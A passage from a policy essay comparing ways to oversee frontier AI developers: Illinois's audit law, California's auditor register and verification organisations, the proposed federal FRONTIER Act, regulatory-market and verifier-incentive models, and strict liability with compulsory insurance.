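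No such board exists for AI. Until one does, they want investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of audit quality, though they expect this softer pressure to work only up to a point. They also concede that, even with the accounting board in place, financial auditors have continued to struggle with conflicts of interest since the 2002 reforms.

### What an auditor would do in Illinois

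California legislators tried twice to require AI audits before Illinois did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year, legislators proposed audits from 2030 in an early version of SB 53, which is now the state's law on frontier developers. A California Assembly committee's analysis shows that they dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

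Illinois then passed an audit law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley mentions similar duties in the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and in Vietnam, where a law requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before release.

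The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

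An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or a joint investment like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would.

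The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The act gives the auditor no explicit right to test models or question staff, so the auditor would have to argue that the audit requires it.

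The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given real power to the senior people responsible for safety. The auditor must describe her methods, the kinds of evidence she saw and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the results.

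The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. If either asks to see the report, the developer may redact that copy too.

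Under the Illinois act, the auditor sees more than the official who can punish the company. The vetoed California bill would have given the state's attorney general the unredacted report. The Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that officials may still obtain one in some cases, perhaps during an investigation.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million the first time a developer fails to get an audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework, and $3 million each time after that. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could also guide regulators and serve as evidence in other lawsuits. This gives a company a reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit for that purpose. It also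 gives the company a reason to involve its lawyers in what staff write down. Cooley advises clients to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court.

### Whether the law rewards weak promises

The Illinois audit tests compliance with one section of the act, and the most important duty in that section is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer decides how demanding the framework is. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the act doesn't say which capabilities are too dangerous to release, or how good the protection has to be.

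Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" for one. If both then release such a model with a modest filter, an auditor would report a breach by the first and would probably pass the second, although the public faces the same danger from both.

In the running example, a developer that skips the $10 million measure comes out $6 million ahead. If its framework had promised the measure, a first penalty of at most $1 million would still leave it at least $5 million ahead, before any damage to its reputation. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises but not to make them, because there would be no breach to report if the framework had never mentioned the measure.

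Several features of the act counteract this. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so rivals and journalists can see what it dropped. The framework must cover all ten subjects, and the developer must not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk. An audit also makes a strong promise more believable and therefore more valuable, though mainly when the promise covers measures that customers want for themselves.

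The Illinois act may therefore lead a developer that expects its safety record to attract customers to write a stronger framework, but it gives other developers a reason to write a vague one. Common standards would narrow the gap between these frameworks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies, and they note that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against. Under the Illinois act, the auditor has to recommend ways to improve compliance but doesn't have to assess whether the framework itself was good enough.

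The act also covers a narrower range of risks than Brundage and colleagues propose to audit. It concerns risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or other crimes that an AI system commits without supervision, or a model's escape from control. Their audits would also cover more ordinary failures, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

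### California's registry and the Assure Act

Illinois leaves developers to find competent auditors themselves, while California has started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

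According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". They must pay an annual fee, show their registration number in advertisements and give the client a signed statement that they followed the law. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with the client during the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

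An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months before and after an audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company next year has a reason to be lenient. But a longer ban could shrink the small pool of people with the skills for this work, many of whom have worked for AI companies or may want to.

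AB 1405 gives California some of the powers that Brundage and colleagues want for their oversight board, but the summary doesn't mention routine inspections of auditors' work. The law also doesn't require any developer to get an audit. A 2025 California Senate committee analysis defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. If the final law keeps that definition, the register will at first matter little to frontier developers, because SB 53 doesn't require them to be audited.

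On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced California's Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or Assure Act. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors, according to her official page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The legislature has only just received the bill,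 and California's two previous attempts to require audits of frontier developers failed.

Congress could also override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed it as written in 2027, it would probably suspend much of the Assure Act, and it might suspend the Illinois audits for their first two years. The Illinois act already allows developers to follow a federal law instead, if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

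Some developers now ask for regulation. Anthropic has proposed compulsory outside evaluation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. His statement supports legal limits but doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular audit rule. Companies risk little by favouring regulation in general, so their response to the text of the Assure Act will be better evidence of what they are willing to accept.

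### The danger of form-filling

Critics fear that compulsory audits will become formalities that cost money and make dangerous companies look respectable. For example, an auditor might check that a safety committee met four times a year, and the company might respond by holding four meetings without making any decisions. Brundage and colleagues treat this as one of the main threats to their own proposal. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who are judged by a measure start to work on the measure instead of what it stands for. AI makes the problem worse because the technology can change in months, while official standards often take years to revise.

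One proposal is to fix the goals of an audit in general terms and let the methods change. The auditor, rather than the developer, would choose the tests and could widen the enquiry if she found something worrying. She would keep her test questions secret, and the developer would promise not to train its models on them. She would also attack the safeguards as a criminal might, a practice borrowed from the security firms that companies hire to break into their computers. Before seeing any results, she would write down what counts as a pass. If the developer refused her access without a good reason, she would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

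These measures would make it harder to pass an audit with paperwork alone, but they depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues recognise that flexible standards encourage developers to shop around for a lenient opinion. Their proposal therefore needs the oversight board more than a checklist system would, because someone has to notice when an auditor uses that flexibility to favour a client.

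The Illinois act adopts a few of their safeguards, including the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits. But the act sets no minimum assurance level and doesn't provide for anyone to check the auditor's work. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the field has no accepted, detailed criteria for judging frontier AI. An auditor could investigate thoroughly under these rules, but could probably also satisfy them by mostly comparing the company's documents with each other.

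## Licensed private verifiers that compete to certify developers

An Illinois auditor reports on whether a developer kept its promises, so a developer that promised little can pass. Supporters of licensed verifiers want an outside expert to judge whether the developer's systems are safe enough, whatever it promised. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of the non-profit Fathom, calls this "an independent crash test of the products themselves".

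The government would decide what counts as safe enough, and the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that it licenses would do the testing.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) is an early and detailed account of the idea. Hadfield and Jack Clark both had ties to OpenAI at the time, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

One of their examples is self-driving cars. The government sets a maximum accident rate but doesn't tell carmakers how to achieve it. It licenses several private regulators, which later writers call verifiers, and each has to show that its methods can keep accidents below the limit. Every carmaker must hire a verifier, but it can choose which one and switch later. The verifier writes the detailed rules. It might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, and fine a company that ignores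 its warnings. The government compares the accident records of the verifiers' clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of a verifier whose clients crash too often.

Clark and Hadfield argue mainly that a market for oversight would attract private investment, and engineers who would never join a government agency. In 2017 Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. OpenAI's safety team, for example, could leave the company and sell its methods to the whole industry. Verifiers could also update their tests faster than legislators can amend a law, and companies might show them data that they would not give a government. Officials would oversee perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies.

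Verifiers in this design compete on cost and efficiency but not on how safe their clients are, because each must meet the government's safety target to keep its licence. A verifier can win clients by finding cheaper ways to meet that target or, if the government measures safety badly, by asking less of them.

AI catastrophes would be too rare for a government to compare verifiers by counting them, as it could with car crashes. Suppose one verifier's clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another's have a 0.1% chance. Even the first group has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to judge the verifiers by near misses, test results and its own inspections, which would take much of the expertise it hoped to get from the market. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments must be able to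 evaluate verifiers' results and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic. That threat would be hard to believe if one verifier served half the industry and its clients had no other verifier to switch to.

Clark and Hadfield also warn that a market with only two or three developers may be too small to support competing verifiers. A verifier needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them to a better rival. They worry that verifiers will help clients cheat, and that after a bad accident politicians will start dictating details they had left to the market. They regard credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as failures of similar arrangements, but see more promise in the private certification of medical devices.

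### Ball's and Fathom's versions

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a version he calls "private governance". He compares it to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay that criticises the whole approach.

Clark and Hadfield would require every developer to hire a verifier, but Fathom would make it voluntary. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check whether companies meet them, and companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a summary of a panel discussion, lists child safety, data privacy and the ability to control a system among the outcomes that Fathom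 wants verifiers to assess.

The trusted signal works like the voluntary audits described earlier and has the same weaknesses. Legal clarity is a new incentive, since it would put a certified developer in a stronger position if someone sued over harm caused by its system.

### How to pay a verifier

A developer gains nothing from hiring a diligent verifier if a careless one charges less for the same certificate, so someone other than the developer has to reward verifiers for being diligent. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model to study how a government could do this when it cannot tell good verifiers from bad ones in advance.

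Their model has 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies. Each verifier moves first and decides whether to invest in tools and experts. In the main example, a high-quality verifier catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a low-quality one never does. The companies see which kind of verifier they have before they decide whether to take safety precautions. They can follow one of three strategies:

- **Always safe:** the company takes precautions under any verifier.
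- **Always unsafe:** it skips them under any verifier.
- **Conditional:** it takes precautions only if the verifier is high-quality.

Two companies then race to bring a new AI system to market. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If a verifier catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

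Precautions cost 1 unit, and the prize is worth 100, averaged over the length of a safe race. Without effective verification, two companies that both take precautions have an equal chance of winning, so each expects about 49 after paying for them. If only one skips them, it expects about 60, because it finishes first and in less time, which outweighs the risk of disaster. If both skip them, each expects about 30. Each company does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both took them.

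A high-quality verifier makes staying safe the better choice for a company, whatever its rival does. Against a safe rival, staying safe yields a payoff of 49 and skipping precautions about 44. Against an unsafe rival, staying safe yields about 39 and skipping precautions about 25. A 60% detection rate is therefore enough to make both companies choose safety.

Verification is most useful when the danger is high enough for society to want precautions but too low for companies to settle on them unprompted. Bova and colleagues call this the "dilemma zone". If *s* is the speed advantage of an unsafe company and *r* is its chance of disaster, then for a large prize the zone is roughly

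1 − 1/*s* < *r* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the chance of disaster ranges from 33% to 78%. These figures are far too high to describe most AI products, and the model is better for comparing incentives than for predicting accident rates.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", in which the government pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that misses a violation. Alternatively, the government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a verifier catches, which looks efficient because it pays only for results.

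In the main example, being high-quality costs a verifier 1 unit more than being low-quality, and the government's payment is 1.2. (These units are separate from the companies' payoffs.) The verifier's profit then depends on how the companies behave:

| Companies' strategy | Bounty, high-quality verifier | Bounty, low-quality verifier | Vigilant, high-quality verifier | Vigilant, low-quality verifier |
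|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a verifier always does better by not investing. A larger bounty would not solve this. If the government paid 2 units, investing would be profitable while companies were always unsafe, but conditional companies would respond to a high-quality verifier by behaving safely. The verifier would then catch nobody and lose its investment. Once it stopped investing, the companies would skip precautions again. Bova and colleagues add that bounties tempt verifiers to exaggerate or invent violations.

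The vigilant incentive works with conditional companies because the verifier gets paid for deterring them. If it invests, the companies behave safely, there is nothing to miss, and it keeps 0.2 after costs. If it doesn't invest, they skip precautions, it misses the violation, and it loses the payment. In general, if diligence costs *k* extra and a low-quality verifier has a detection rate of *q*, the payment must exceed

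*k* / (1 − *q*²).

The square seems to arise because two companies are racing and the verifier has to catch both. When *q* is zero, the payment only has to cover the extra cost of diligence.

Bova and colleagues then calculate what happens in the long run if verifiers and companies copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, verifiers stop investing, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. Vigilant incentives lead many but not all verifiers to invest. One reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that once companies are always safe, a lazy verifier earns 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2. Verifiers then become lazy, which eventually makes it profitable for companies to cheat again.

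A government inspector with the same detection rate as the verifiers does better in the dilemma zone, where it deters every company. Bova and colleagues still prefer verifiers when the size of the risks is unknown. An inspector would keep slowing companies down even where society would gain from letting them take risks, whereas verifiers would stop investing if they could not deter anyone. But Bova and colleagues also find that such overregulation matters much less when accidents do great harm to outsiders, so their case for verifiers is weakest for catastrophic risks.

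### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the government finds out whenever a verifier misses a violation. If it found out only with probability *d*, a low-quality verifier facing conditional companies would keep its payment with probability 1 − *d*. The payment would then have to exceed *k* / *d*, where *k* is the extra cost of diligence, to make diligence worthwhile. If the government discovered one miss in ten, it would have to pay more than ten times that extra cost. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, so the government would still have to pay to build that expertise.

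Companies must also be able to tell a diligent verifier from a lazy one, or a verifier's diligence would not deter them from hiring it. They probably could, since they would see what the verifier asked for and how well its staff understood the answers.

In *Both eyes open*, the published version of the paper, Bova et al. (2024) report that the benefits weaken when there are about ten AI companies instead of 50, but that reducing the number of verifiers to ten makes no difference. The weaker result is probably more relevant because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

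The model also leaves out collusion. In practice, as Bova and colleagues expect, companies would probably pay more to a verifier that they thought would judge them favourably. A vigilant payment would have to outweigh that temptation as well as the cost of diligence, and if winning the race were valuable enough, a company could outbid the government. (Evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes later.)

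### How California dropped the legal defence

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put Fathom's voluntary version of this system into law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that little of the original incentive remained.

Under the 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have submitted a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including those of cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. It would have certified AI models and products that met its requirements and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer did.

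In an early draft, a certificate was an "affirmative defense", meaning that a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its system was certified at the time. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would still have helped developers a great deal, because they usually know much more than an injured person about how they tested their systems.

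After the state's frontier-developer law, SB 53, took effect, a new draft removed the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs, and put a state commission in charge of them. By June 2026 the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the minimum legal requirements and another for developers that went well beyond them.

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, records arguments for and against the bill. Fathom sponsored it. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that safety standards would become obsolete if legislators wrote them into law, but that a standing body could update them. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field it affects. TechNet, a trade association, feared that developers would face a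 different definition of good practice in each state.

The committee's amendments added a rule that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit but doesn't have to presume that the developer was careful.

SB 813 passed without the liability shield that LawAI's essay describes, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The essay incorrectly says that the bill failed.

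The final law also dropped the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge developers market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

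California's law adopts the approval of verifiers from Clark and Hadfield's design, but not its requirements that developers hire a verifier and that the government set safety outcomes. Applicants for approval propose their own benchmarks and methods instead. Approved IVOs may still become useful to insurers, cautious customers or future lawmakers. Until then, a developer's main reasons to hire one are reputation and an uncertain advantage in court.

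### Connecticut, Virginia and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut has kept more of the legal incentive. According to LawAI, a law enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The pilot could show whether developers will volunteer for verification in return for a partial defence. But the limit of five verifiers could restrict the competition the idea depends on.

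Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition reports that a 2026 law, HB 797, directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

The federal proposal is closer to Clark and Hadfield's original design because it makes verification compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as a successor to the Great American AI Act draft. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee.

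The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the developer and a new under secretary of commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to answer the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then say whether it considered the answer adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend work on the model.

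The rule for revoking an IVO's licence resembles a vigilant incentive. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified fell short of the safety standard, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. A verifier would therefore lose its business if it missed a violation, but not if it deterred or reported one. The under secretary could also order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which would make missed violations easier to discover.

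The bill's other rules weaken this incentive. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. It could lose its licence for careless work but would not have to compensate the victims. Few companies would meet the "very large" threshold, so revoking a major IVO's licence could leave them short of alternatives. To monitor some of these risks, the bill would require an annual report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

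A developer could also reject good advice from an IVO without facing a fine under the bill itself, although the bill tells the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day are for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports.

The safety standard has a further gap because it requires only enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the running example, suppose the model brings $1 billion in benefits and the $10 million measure lowers the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, which cuts expected harm from $80 million to $40 million. The benefits outweigh the risk with or without the measure, so an IVO could pass the model without it, even though the measure is well worth its cost.

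Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party auditing and verification of catastrophic risks, and it is aimed partly at the Illinois audit law. Developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), but the summary lists no liability defence for them.

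### Whether a legal defence makes developers safer

A defence in court can undo the incentive that liability creates. If the developer in the running example were liable for all the harm it caused, skipping the $10 million measure would add $40 million to its expected liability, so it would buy the measure. If a certificate let it defeat 80% of claims, skipping the measure would add only $8 million, so it would skip the measure unless the certificate required it.

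More generally, if a certificate defeats a share *f* of claims and doesn't require the measure, a fully liable developer buys it only when

(1 − *f*) × *Δp* × *H* > *C*,

where *Δp* × *H* is again the expected harm that the measure prevents and *C* is its cost. With these figures, a defence against more than 75% of claims removes the reason to buy it.

Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme needs some reward, because otherwise the developers that most need checking will stay away. They are right that the reward could be powerful. Using the same accident risks, a fully liable developer would face these expected costs, leaving aside the verifier's fee:

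| Developer's choice | Safety measure | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no measure | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |
| No certificate, with measure | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Strict certificate that requires the measure | $10 million | $8 million | $18 million |
| Lax certificate that does not | $0 | $16 million | $16 million |

The strict certificate would save the developer $32 million compared with buying the measure alone. The lax one would save it another $2 million, so the developer would choose the lax one if both were on sale. Competition between verifiers would then leave the public less safe than it would be under full liability with no certificates. The government could prevent this by refusing to license lax verifiers, if it could recognise them. Even under the strict certificate, accident victims would lose most of their right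 to compensation.

The reply is stronger when developers pay for only part of the harm they cause. Without a certificate, a developer buys the measure only if it bears more than 25% of the harm. If the only certificate available is strict, and the developer bears harm only through lawsuits, it benefits from buying the measure to get the certificate once its share exceeds about 14%. A defence could therefore lead developers that bear between 14% and 25% of the harm to buy a measure they would otherwise skip.

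The developer in the running example bears only 10%. Without a certificate or the measure, it expects to lose $8 million. The strict certificate would cut its expected losses to $0.8 million but require it to spend $10 million on the measure, so it would be better off staying out of the scheme.

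## Liability and compulsory insurance as the source of pressure

A licensed verifier that passes a dangerous developer may lose its licence, but it doesn't pay for the accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote the LawAI essay that criticises letting developers hire their own verifiers. He wants insurers to do the checking, because an insurer that misjudges a developer pays for the mistake. The law would make developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires officials to judge whether a model is safe.

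### Making developers pay for harm

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI. He was responding to three scholars who thought tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would buy the $10 million measure in the running example. It would also have a reason to look for other cheap precautions without waiting for a regulator to identify them.

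In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, Weil says American law falls short of this in two ways. Injured people usually have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In theory, skipping a $10 million precaution that would prevent $40 million of harm is negligent. But Trout notes that courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if every developer skips the precaution, the victims may get nothing.

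Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. He compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite (*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Noema). Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. That objection is probably strongest for customers, who pay for a developer's liability through higher prices, and weaker for people who are not customers.

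Strict liability also doesn't help victims who can't tell whom to sue. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer is strictly liable but can pay at most $800 million. A $4 billion accident would bankrupt it, but so would an $800 million one. Lowering the chance of the accident by one percentage point therefore saves it only $8 million, and it skips the $10 million measure. If *W* is the most a developer can pay, it buys the measure when

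*Δp* × min(*W*, *H*) > *C*,

where *Δp* is again the reduction in the chance of the accident, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of the measure. Here *W* would have to exceed $1 billion.

Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $4 billion, and the measure lowers the annual chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. An insurer that set its premium equal to its expected claims would charge $80 million a year without the measure and $40 million with it. The developer would buy the measure to save $40 million a year in premiums. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that bankruptcy lets it escape. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

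Studies of pollution support the basic argument. Trout reports strong evidence that companies with too few assets to pay for environmental damage take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces this problem.

But $800 million is small for a frontier developer. Trout asked which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most he thinks private insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not have paid, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that limited assets were not the main reason the industry underspends on safety. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He gives more weight to competition for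 customers, overconfidence, and the fact that rivals can copy safety research.

An insurer might correct some of these problems too. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout points out that a fireproof house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain from safety research that any of them could use. The insurer might also be less optimistic than its clients, since the fastest developer is often the one that most underestimates the danger.

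### How an insurer changes conduct

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. If the developer had full cover at a fixed premium, it would gain nothing from the safety measure, compared with $8 million without insurance.

Insurers can counteract this in several ways. They can inspect a company before covering it, refuse to cover it, or require precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, require clients to protect their accounts with more than a password. Insurers can also charge careful clients less, exclude certain losses, and make the client pay the first part of any claim. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect the American plants it covers, and adjusts each premium according to what they find.

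The LawAI essay proposes annual insurance policies that cover everything a developer does. A major training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, so developers would have a reason to open them to outside testers.

The effect on the developer depends on how closely the premium follows the real risk, and on how much of the loss the developer still bears. This table shows what it would gain each year from the $10 million measure under two kinds of policy:

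| Share of the risk reduction reflected in the premium | Insurer pays the full $4 billion | Developer pays the first $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | $40 million | $40 million |
| Half | $20 million | $24 million |
| One tenth | $4 million | $11.2 million |
| None | $0 | $8 million |

With full cover, the developer buys the safety measure only if the premium reflects more than a quarter of the risk reduction. If the developer pays the first $800 million of a loss, one sixteenth is enough. According to Trout, Weil prefers insurance that starts only when the developer's own assets run out, which makes the scheme much less dependent on accurate inspection.

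Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that in some areas private insurers are better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Trout also finds that insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes made frequent small pollution worse.

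### Whether insurers can price precautions

An insurer can profit if its premiums cover its claims overall. To make its clients safer, it also has to charge careful clients less than careless ones, which is harder.

Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have recognised, even with little data, but not dangers that nobody has thought of. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers did much worse with the September 11 attacks and with businesses closed by COVID-19.

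Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Schwarcz and Wolff draw a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers assess clients with questionnaires that don't measure how well safeguards work, and they set most premiums by revenue or type of business, so companies that invest in security often get no discount. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks insurers needed to reduce risk as well as price it. A large and profitable AI insurance market could have the same weakness.

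An insurer would learn little about rare AI accidents from claims, just as a government would learn little about verifiers from clean records. Even an insurer covering five developers, each with a 2% annual chance of an accident, might need decades of claims data to tell whether a safety measure worked.

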